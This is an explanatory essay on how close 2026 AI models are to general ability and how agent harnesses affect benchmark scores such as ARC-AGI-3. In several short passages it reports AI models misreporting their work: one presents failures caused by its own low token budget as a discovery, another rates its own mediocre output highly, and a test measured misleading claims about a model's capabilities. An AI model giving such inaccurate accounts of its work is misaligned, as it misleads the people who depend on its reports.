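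Current systems are improving, though. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas every model a year earlier was clearly below it. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so the rate of improvement is hard to estimate. Designing an AI evaluation is also a specialist's job, and hardly any ordinary adults would clear METR's bar.

AI companies have a larger supply of untidy tasks because their researchers hand work to agents every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers this use within the company. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers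 choosing better tasks to delegate.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference, the process of running a trained model.

These success rates are much lower than METR's horizons suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% success and found that estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the horizon in Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The ratios are rough because Naam got the benchmark figures by converting scores on Epoch's index into METR horizons, but the gap would still be large if the ratios were five times too high.

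METR tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the result, while tasks inside a company often depend on old code, half-remembered decisions and what a colleague really wanted. Some delegated tasks may also be impossible or badly described, and a person would fail those too. The task times are for professional researchers, so a 46% success rate isn't evidence that current systems do worse than ordinary adults.

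### Office software and paid projects

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model in September, includes results on several tests of computer use and professional work:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 26.9% | 31.4% | 41.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 70.2% | Not given | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 55.5% | Not given | 59.3% |

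OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model operates a computer. Astra scored 72.6% on the part of the test that works without internet access, but the score includes partial credit, so it may have fully completed a smaller share of the tasks. Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, compared with 75 for Sol.

OpenAI gives no human score for any of the three tests. People who do AutomationBench's professional tasks for a living would presumably find them easy. An office worker without that training might score above or well below 41.4%. The results are also three months old, and Astra scored more than twice as high as a model released that same summer.

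The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI systems can complete 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields to a professional standard. A reader's comment under the article by Hong and colleagues quotes a best score of 2.5%, with GPT-5 at 1.7%. In 45.6% of the failures the work was below professional standard, and in another 35.7% it was incomplete or malformed. These figures date from 2025 and are a poor guide to a model from late 2026. Few adults could complete many of the projects either, since someone who can edit a video usually can't also draw up plans for a building.

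OpenAI's GDPval also tests professional tasks, but the company's launch results for Astra don't include a score on it. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise both GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. That choice may be sensible for investors, but it makes GDPx a worse test of generality than the other two, because it excludes the ordinary work on which a narrow system would be most likely to fail.

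### Things most adults can do

A task that almost any adult can do but current systems can't would be better evidence that these systems aren't AGI. Computer-based tasks of this kind are getting harder to find.

Unfamiliar interfaces used to be a good example of where systems fail, but Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a harder problem from November, when Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, apparently with no public instructions available. The model did something very few adults could do: it figured out how to control the lights and the knob by studying the keyboard's software, and it wrote six games, all on the first try.

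Vision is still a weakness, as the 2026 test with the steaming coffee mugs showed, but it is improving quickly. On a test of transcribing sheet music, where 1 is perfect, OpenAI reports 0.84 for Astra and 0.19 for Sol. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right button or menu on a crowded screen, Astra scored 92.7% and Sol 76.9%. So poor vision is becoming a less likely explanation when Astra fails at office work.

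Running a small business takes more sustained judgment. In September, Huxiu reported that an AI-run shop in San Francisco had lost $62,000 in its first four months. The AI fell behind on the rent and carelessly approved staff leave. Many human owners also lose money in their first months, and nobody ran an identical shop with a human manager for comparison. The mistakes are therefore stronger evidence than the loss, since most adults know that rent is due every month and that somebody has to be in the shop.

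Mollick told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year with no more than 20 minutes of human attention a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople about planned park and water projects, then read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced this plan. The experiment shows that the model can plan a business, but Mollick stopped it before launch, so we don't know whether the model can run one.

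Physical work is the clearest remaining gap for language models, largely because they have no bodies. The AGI Society lists research on robots and on the safety of Waymo's self-driving cars among the evidence about machine abilities, but the robots and cars are different systems from Astra.

Whether current models fall short in social ability is less clear. Huxiu writes that Google DeepMind judges them worse than ordinary people at learning from new experience, keeping track of long conversations and reading social situations. That is plausible, but DeepMind's March 2026 framework paper contains no measured profile of a real model's abilities to support it.

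### Mistakes that go unnoticed

In one of Epoch's tasks, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then confidently presented these failures as a key finding about the models, without mentioning that the low budget explained them. A tired graduate student could also set the budget too low, but most researchers would be suspicious of so many blank runs and check the set-up before writing anything.

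Hong found similar problems in the newer models. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to review its own work may not reveal the flaws.

Current systems also show weak judgment in design. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's style, but it still produced a graph cluttered with too much information. A human designer given the same task made a simple chart.

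Mollick saw the same pattern when Fable 5.2 rebuilt a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The research was extensive, and checks found no major errors. But the first version was a dull website with tests, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model also interpreted poems confidently without accounting for what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes when prompted, but did not find any of them on its own.

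The models had the skill but not the ability to see that it was needed. People usually have both. A designer who can make a clean chart can generally see that another one is cluttered, and an employee who doesn't know how to do something often hesitates or asks. Models show fewer of these warning signs, so checking their work takes a lot of effort even when most of it is good.

Some of this is improving. OpenAI reports that the rate of misleading claims about a model's own capabilities fell from 12.2% for Sol to 4.2% for Astra on an internal test. But it is easier for a model to identify what tools it has than to assess whether its conclusion is right.

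### Uneven intelligence or a large collection of skills?

Mollick defines AGI as an AI that can match most human experts in most kinds of intellectual work done on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" that, or "Jagged AGI". On this reading, the system has one general intelligence with some gaps. The same model hacked a keyboard, planned a business and annotated Auden's reading list, though nobody had trained it specifically for those jobs.

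The other reading is that developers have given models a very wide set of skills without the robustness that people expect from general intelligence. The best evidence for this is that models do worse on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI says that Astra had "targeted training for professional environments", so its jump on AutomationBench could come from better general ability or from practice on similar tasks.

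Existing scores can't easily settle where current systems still fail at work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scores 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering on Epoch's index, while Fable 5.1 scores 167 for software engineering. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a benchmark can show which of two models is better without showing how much better. A small increase in score could therefore correspond to a huge gain in real ability or to almost none.

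METR's judgment tasks are more informative. Models are easiest to train on problems where a program can check the answer, and no program can check whether an evaluation is useful to METR. Opus 5.5's progress on that task is therefore some evidence that general ability is improving along with the trained skills. The evidence would be stronger if METR had more such tasks and the models had produced something its staff wanted to use.

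A more direct test would pick jobs at random from a full list of occupations, including ones that no AI company has trained for. If models did about as well on the jobs no company had trained for as on familiar office work, that would support the first reading, while much worse results would support the second. Running each job many times would also show whether a model fails the same tasks every time, which would suggest that it lacks an ability, or different tasks each time, which would suggest that it is unreliable.

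Researchers could separately test whether a model notices its own mistakes by giving it a flawed draft it wrote, without hinting that anything is wrong. A system that reliably found and fixed the problems would have closed much of the gap that Epoch and Mollick describe. Researchers would also have to give ordinary adults the same tests, after a little training, to show which of these failures are unique to machines.

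## How does a harness work, and why can it help a fixed model?

A harness controls what the model sees and whether anything checks the result. It doesn't change the model's weights, but it can determine whether a long task succeeds. When an agent forgets an instruction or gives a wrong total, the fault may lie in the model or in the harness.

### One turn of the loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Stripped of detail, a harness of this kind does the following:

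```
log = [instructions, list of tools, the user's task]

repeat:
    context = build_context(log, notes)
    output  = model(context)
    add output to log, including its reasoning

    if output contains a tool request:
        result = run(the requested tool)
        add result to log
    else:
        show output to the user and stop

    if log is too long:
        log = trim_or_summarise(log)
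```

In Bolin's example, a programmer asks for a diagram in a project's README file. The harness reads the file on the first pass through the loop and might edit it on the next. The turn ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool call, and a single turn can include hundreds of these calls.

The harness resends the history with every call, so the model processes far more text than the log contains. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the log ends up at 100,000 tokens, but the model has processed about 5 million. Codex reduces the computation needed by reusing earlier results for the part of the text that hasn't changed.

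de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, argues that an agent harness needs four things: a loop, tools, some management of the context, and controls that don't depend on the model's obedience. Without the controls, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reports.

### What each part makes up for

Tools make up for the fact that a model only produces text. A bookkeeping agent that can run code, for example, can write a short program to add 300 invoices exactly instead of predicting the total digit by digit. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a winning entry by Tufa Labs, in which a small open model played unfamiliar games by writing and running Python. The team found that the model played worse with ready-made tools and better when it improvised.

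Notes saved in files make up for the limited context window. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes Claude playing a Pokémon game over thousands of steps. Claude kept notes on its goals, the areas it had explored and the attacks that worked, and reread them whenever the harness cleared its context. Notes can also carry over from one session to the next, which some people count as learning.

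A harness can save a model from repeating work by keeping its reasoning between steps. Some harnesses discard the model's private reasoning after each step, and OpenAI found that the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness did this. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again before every move. When the harness kept the reasoning, the model spent less time on each move and followed more coherent strategies.

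A long job eventually fills the context window, and the harness then has to shorten the context. Truncation deletes the oldest messages, which may include the rules the model worked out at the start. Compaction replaces the history with a summary. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the model writes a summary that keeps design decisions and unsolved bugs, and the harness adds the five most recently used files. A shorter context also helps before the window is full, because models get worse at recalling information as the context grows.

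A summary can leave out a detail that only matters later. The system in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* therefore stores the full log outside the context window, where the agent can look things up. Truncation is sometimes good enough, though, and the Tufa Labs agent used it.

Sub-agents keep a long search out of the main context. For example, the main agent might start a separate run, with an empty context window, to read 40 contracts and find those that expire this year. That run may use tens of thousands of tokens but returns a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000, which the main agent then has to rely on.

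Engineers add each of these parts because they think the model can't manage without it, but a later model may not need it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish jobs too early as it approached its context limit, so Anthropic built a harness that cleared the context window and had a fresh run continue the work. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this problem, so the resets became unnecessary.

### The arithmetic of checking

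Long jobs are hard partly because errors compound. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, it gets $n$ steps in a row right with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, it gets 100 steps in a row right about 37% of the time. The AI researcher Yann LeCun applied the same reasoning to the tokens of a model's output in 2023, as *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) recounts.

A harness can raise the success rate of each step by checking the answer and trying again. Suppose a checker catches a share $c$ of wrong answers. Each attempt then ends in one of three ways:

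- The answer is right and the checker accepts it, with probability $p$.
- The answer is wrong and the checker misses it, with probability $(1-p)(1-c)$.
- The answer is wrong and the checker catches it, with probability $(1-p)c$, so the harness repeats the step.

The harness keeps going until the checker accepts an answer, so the final answer is right with probability

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-c)}$$

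With $p = 0.99$ and $c = 0.9$, this is $0.99/0.991$, or about 99.9%. The chance of completing all 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to about 90%. Apart from the checks, this takes only about one extra attempt per 100 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same effect as the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing without a mistake. That number is $\ln(0.5)/\ln(p)$, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%.

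Checking every step isn't always efficient. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider a harness that checks after every few steps and, if it finds an error, returns to the last point that passed a check. If 1% of steps go wrong and a perfect check takes as much work as a step, checking about every ten steps requires the least work overall.

A harness can also take a vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The harness used separate model calls for each move and repeated them until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

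$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

At $p = 0.99$ and $k = 4$, the voting picks a wrong move about once in 100 million moves, so the whole solution has about a 99% chance of being perfect. The actual run had no errors, although the model was fairly small.

### When mistakes repeat

The 90% figure assumes that the checker never rejects a right answer and that the harness can retry without limit. It also assumes that errors are independent, so getting a step wrong once doesn't make the model more likely to get it wrong again.

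A checker that wrongly rejects right answers mostly makes the job more expensive. If it rejected 20% of them, the chance of completing all 100 steps would fall only from 90% to 88%, but the job would take about 126 attempts instead of 101.

Repeated mistakes do much more damage. Suppose a model gets 99 out of 100 kinds of step right every time and always gets the other one wrong, perhaps because it misunderstands a bookkeeping rule. Its average is still 99%, but every retry of the bad step gives another wrong answer. A checker that misses one error in ten will let one through sooner or later. The table gives the chance of completing 100 randomly chosen steps:

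| Type of mistake | Without a checker | With a checker that catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| All random | 37% | 90% |
| Half random, half repeated on every attempt | 37% | 58% |
| All repeated on every attempt | 37% | 37% |

A limit on retries would help in the last two cases, because the harness could stop after a few rejections and ask a person.

Real models seem to be somewhere in the middle. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 calculations with very large numbers. It got 4.9% of steps wrong. At that rate, 45% of unchecked chains should succeed, and 51 out of 100 did. But some steps were much more error-prone than others, so retries were more likely to fail on the steps that needed them. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports a similar problem in programming. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the hard ones that remain, a program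 that passes the tests is more likely to have a hidden bug.

The checker may also make the same mistakes as the model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. A model that checks answers by comparing them with its own will accept any mistake it shares. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even switching to a different kind of AI judge made little difference, because LLM judges repeated nearly all of that judge's confident errors.

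Checking the same answer many times and taking a majority vote doesn't reliably fix this. In a worked example in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), most wrong answers are convincing enough that the checker accepts each one three times out of four. A majority vote then accepts them almost every time, and the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 56% to 50%.

Retrying can do harm if the harness always keeps the second answer. Suppose a checker flags 100 answers, 60 of them wrong. If the retry fixes six of the wrong answers but spoils eight of the 40 right ones, the harness ends up with two fewer right answers. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) derives the general condition under which retrying helps. In its test, replacing every flagged answer added only eight correct answers across 1,319 questions, which could easily have been chance.

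Errors can also lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total and planted mistakes in the record of their earlier answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the models made afterwards, although models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports the opposite trend on longer and more varied work, where an agent's risk of failing falls as it gets further into a task. This may be because the runs that survive the early stages are mostly on easier tasks. Either way, $p^n$ is only a first approximation.

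### Any computation at all

In theory, a harness can let a fixed model carry out any computation that a computer can. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) proved this for an existing LLM with an external memory. A model that reads a limited amount of text and always responds to it in the same way can't do this alone, because some computations require keeping track of more information than fits in its context.

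The proof uses a Turing machine, Alan Turing's simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and a current state. For each state and symbol, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. For example, when the machine Schuurmans chose reads 0 in state A, it writes 0, moves right and switches to state B. This machine has only 15 states and two symbols, but it is universal, so it can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape starts with a suitable description of the other machine.

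Schuurmans wrote one prompt for each state. A short program stored the tape, inserted the current symbol into the right prompt and sent it to Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model. The program then used the model's output to update the tape and choose the next prompt. The model always gave the same output for the same prompt, so Schuurmans had to test only 29 cases. The model got all 29 right, so it will get every step of every computation right, however many steps there are, provided the program has enough memory to store the tape.

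In this set-up, the surrounding program did some of the computing, since it interpreted the model's outputs and moved the head. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) removed most of that help in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. They wrote a single prompt that made Gemini 1.5 Pro apply 2,027 rules correctly, and the model's output was simply added to the end of the text it would read later.

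These proofs refute the claim that fixed weights or a limited context window make some computations impossible for an agent, but they don't show that an agent could find the right computation for a problem. The model only applies one small rule at a time, and someone else has to supply the program. Schuurmans also had to write the prompts by hand and couldn't get the model to follow "if-then-else" instructions reliably. A laptop with enough memory is universal in the same sense, but it still needs the right program to solve a problem.

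The Towers of Hanoi result has the same limitation. Meyerson and colleagues assume that someone has already divided the task into steps, and they treat finding a good division automatically as an open problem. Textbooks give the method for the puzzle, but choosing the steps is most of the work in a task like "make this business profitable".

### What a harness can't add

In the formula for checking and retrying, the success rate stays at $p$ if $c = 0$, because the checker catches no errors. If $p = 0$, retrying can't help, because the model never gets the step right. But a harness can help a lot even when the model is rarely right. A model that has the right idea once in 20 independent attempts has a 95% chance of having it at least once in 60, and a good checker can then pick it out.

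The furniture maker's agent booked a customer's deposit as income. If the model never considers that the firm still owes the customer a table, notes, votes and sub-agents will only preserve the mistake. The firm's accountant could add an instruction about deposits, but then the judgement would come from the accountant. Zhao and colleagues make it a rule of their theory that a harness can move, store and reuse content, but that all of it must originally come from the input, the model or a tool.

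An experiment at Anthropic shows the same limit. An engineer had Claude build a program for making video games, first as a single agent and then in a harness with separate agents for planning, building and testing. Games made with the single agent's program didn't work, while the engineer could play one made with the harness's program. But neither program made it clear that users had to create characters before filling a level. The engineer attributed this to the model's weak intuition about products, which the harness wasn't designed to fix.

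A harness also can't supply a check that nobody knows how to write. A program can test whether a button works, but not whether a page looks good. The engineer at Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their own designs even when the results were plainly mediocre. A separate evaluator was easier to make strict, especially with written criteria that penalised generic layouts, but early versions found real faults and approved the work anyway. When Claude built a music program, the evaluator was even less useful on musical taste, because Claude can't hear.

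Many checks are easy to write once someone has seen the failure. A line of code that flagged blank answers might well have stopped GPT-6 Astra from presenting the effects of its own low token budget as a discovery, but someone first has to realize that blank answers are a risk. Harnesses are therefore likely to help most with tasks people have already seen models fail, and least with tasks that are new to everyone.

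## How much does the harness change what a fixed model can do?

Changing the harness can make no difference or account for most of a model's score. A different harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to nearly 100%. On METR's software tasks, two popular commercial harnesses did no better than very simple ones. The effect depends largely on what the previous harness didn't provide.

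### What the standard harness throws away

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and leaves the model to keep its own notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the features that the model's developer built for managing context.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
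| Notes in the model's visible replies | Carried forward | Carried forward |
| Private reasoning | Discarded after each action | Kept between requests |
| When the history gets too long | The oldest messages disappear | A summary replaces them (compaction) |
| Code and other tools | None | None |

At launch, the standard prompt told the model, "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." A model that worked out the rules in private but replied with only a move therefore lost what it had learned. A later version of the prompt invited notes more explicitly, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

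OpenAI began to suspect this set-up in July 2026, because GPT-5.6 Sol had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* but scored only 7.8% on the 55 semi-private games that ARC Prize uses for official results. OpenAI found that the harness deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold about 42 boards, but a game can take hundreds of moves.

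OpenAI then ran Sol on the 25 public games in both set-ups. Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, while producing about a sixth as much text. OpenAI published only the combined effect of the two settings, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The company also had an obvious interest in the result of its own test. But it uses these settings in ChatGPT and Codex, and trains its models to work with them.

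This result casts doubt on ARC Prize's earlier conclusion that GPT-5.5 had trouble compressing what it saw into a theory. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recordings of the two models, which had both scored below 1%. GPT-5.5 often named the right idea and then dropped it, explaining the same game as Tetris, then Frogger, then Pong. The conclusion may be right, but a player who forgot all their thinking after every move would behave in much the same way.

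Forgetting explains Claude Opus 4.7's failures less well. In one game, it cleared the first level in 37 actions while working from the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model stuck to that theory until the run ended, and a better memory could have reinforced the error.

### Astra at six levels of effort

When OpenAI released Astra in September, ARC Prize ran it in both harnesses on the semi-private games, at every setting for how much the model reasons:

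| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

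The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from maximum effort in one harness and high effort in the other. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points when both use maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. TNW points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

ARC Prize runs each setting once, and the adapter scores don't rise steadily with effort, so differences of a point or two in that column are probably noise. The drop from 35.2% to 17.5% in the standard column is harder to attribute to noise. It may happen because a model with reasoning switched off has to work through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort it does some of that work in private reasoning, which the harness discards.

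The bottom row also suggests that retained reasoning does not explain all of the improvement. If Astra did no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter had none to keep, yet the score still rose by more than 60 points. Most of that gain would have to come from how the adapter handles the rest of the history.

The better harness was also cheaper, with Astra at maximum effort costing about $315 per game in the adapter and $475 in the standard harness. (ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.) Across the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens.

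Many reports of the launch compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. TNW made the same comparison in its launch coverage but later gave 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair one, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

### Code and a complete record

Neither of ARC Prize's harnesses lets the model run code. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one that does. They started with an ordinary coding agent, which could write files and run Python, and added only a text file in which the harness recorded every action, the plan behind it and the resulting board. The agent could search the file at any time.

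On the 25 public games, with at most 500 actions per game, GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% without the log and 41.2% with it. Across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5, the log added 15.7 to 21.0 points. This is one of the cleanest harness experiments on the test because Fox and colleagues kept the model, games and tools the same and repeated the runs.

They also took tools away from GPT-5.5 while leaving the log in place:

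| What GPT-5.5 could do with the log | Score |
|---|---|
| Read it | 23.1% |
| Also search it for patterns | 27.2% |
| Also run Python | 38.3% |
| Also write and edit files | 41.2% |

The agent scored 23.1% with a log but no code, 24.0% with code but no log, and 41.2% with both. With both, it could use code to test theories against the thousands of boards in the log, rather than only page through them. The agent's own notes mattered far less. When the harness wiped the agent's other files before every call, the score fell by half a point.

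The log helped most in games where the current board doesn't show what is happening. In one game the player steers two blocks through a maze at once. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it, because with the log it programmed a simulation of the game and searched for routes of more than 50 moves. In games where the board shows most of the puzzle, the model did well with or without the log.

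Scores also vary by chance from run to run. GPT-5.5's score with the log rises from 41.2% to 60.1% if researchers run each game five times and keep the best result. This 19-point gain is larger than the effect of the log, so comparing a typical run in one harness with the best run in another can make a harness seem to have a large effect when it has none.

### From 30% to 99.95%?

Larger claims followed for Claude Opus 5, which ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports scored 30.16% in July. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in which the same model completed every level using a harness with file operations, text search and a command line. Strands Agents, which promotes this to developers as an ordinary production harness, writes that the contrast shows how much intelligence "gets left on the table" without one.

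The two scores come from different tests. ARC Prize measured the 30.16% itself on the semi-private games, at high effort and without tools. The Strands team measured the 99.95% on the 25 public games, which are freely available, so a model released after them may have been trained on them. The harness was also partly tailored to these games. It was a version of PRO-LONG with a custom runner that saved each board to a file and collected the agent's next moves.

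NVIDIA got 100% with Opus 5 on the same public games, using an agent system it had first built to speed up code for its chips. The system keeps a lasting memory and has a supervisor that steps in when the agent keeps repeating itself without making progress. NVIDIA says the difference between the 30% and the 100% shouldn't be read as a direct measurement of what its system added.

The choice of games could explain part of the 70-point gap. *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's technical paper, describes the public games as materially easier than the semi-private ones, but ARC Prize's testing policy now describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 points higher on the public set, and the policy treats a difference of up to 15 points between the two sets as normal. Both figures are far below 70, so a harness with code tools almost certainly helped Opus 5 a great deal, but the gap doesn't measure how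 much.

### A better model or a better harness?

Models also improved quickly with no help from new harnesses. These are scores on the semi-private games with the standard harness:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The rewritten prompt may have helped the later models a little, but it can't explain a rise from 7.8% to 62.7%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's jump to stronger logical reasoning.

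Sol and Astra allow a rough comparison of the two factors, since both have scores at maximum effort with and without retained reasoning and compaction:

| | Standard harness | Reasoning retained, history compacted | Gain from harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| **Gain from model** | **49.4** | **60.3** | |

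The best combination of model and harness scored 85.3 points higher than the worst. The better model accounts for 49.4 of those points if the model is upgraded first and 60.3 if the harness is upgraded first, which is 58% to 71% of the gain. The better harness accounts for the rest. These figures are approximate because the games differ between the rows and OpenAI's harness for Sol wasn't identical to ARC Prize's adapter.

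The two factors also interact, since keeping a model's reasoning helps more when the reasoning is good. The new harness removed 29% of Sol's shortfall from a perfect score and 96% of Astra's.

A few months earlier, by contrast, changing the harness did much more than moving to the next model. Going from GPT-5.5 to Sol in the standard harness added about 7 points. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on the semi-private games, but 41.2% on the public ones when given code and a log. That was slightly above what Sol later scored with retained reasoning and no code.

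But even with better harnesses, GPT-5.5's best published result under the same 500-action limit is 45.1%, well below Astra's score in the bare standard harness. Similarly, ARC Prize found that Opus 4.6 scored 0% on the game bp35 both without a harness and with one from Duke University that helped elsewhere. Opus 5 later finished the game in the Strands harness.

By November the leading models had near-perfect scores on ARC Prize's *Results* page, with 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. The page doesn't identify the harness behind each score. GPT-6's listed 99.95% matches its score with the adapter, so the newer scores may come from adapters too. They don't establish how these models would perform in the standard harness.

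### Software, dungeons and Pokémon

ARC-AGI-3 may exaggerate the importance of harnesses, because its standard harness withholds so much from the model. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did not complete longer tasks in their developers' polished harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, than in METR's default ones. One default, ReAct, just lets the agent act, see the result and act again. The other, Triframe, adds an advisor before each action.

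This result is surprising because engineers have put a great deal of work into Claude Code and Codex. The explanation may be that a few basic parts provide most of the benefit. Even a simple software harness lets the model run commands and see the results, which leaves fewer problems for additional features to fix.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that runs models in several harnesses, tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 on CORE-Bench, where agents have to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the leaderboard's own harness and 78% in Claude Code. By contrast, Claude Code gave the same model no gain over METR's baseline. A claim that Claude Code improves the model therefore means little unless it names the harness used for comparison.

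Fox and colleagues also tried their log on NetHack, an old dungeon game in which one attempt can take more than 10,000 actions and death is permanent. Each agent played the same dungeon five times in a row. The log made a modest difference on the first attempt, and the benefit grew as the agent had more past failures to look up. After five attempts, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. For the open model Kimi K3, the figures were 11.3% and 5.1%.

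Pokémon gives a less controlled comparison over time. In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in a harness that read the map from the game's memory and offered helper agents for finding paths and solving boulder puzzles. In 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol finished *FireRed*, a remake of essentially the same game, from screenshots alone. Strands Agents quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Fable 5 also did this with a "minimal, vision-only harness". The later models didn't need the map. Their training data probably also included more about Pokémon, which is one reason success at Pokémon didn't predict success in ARC Prize's unfamiliar games.

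### When more machinery doesn't help

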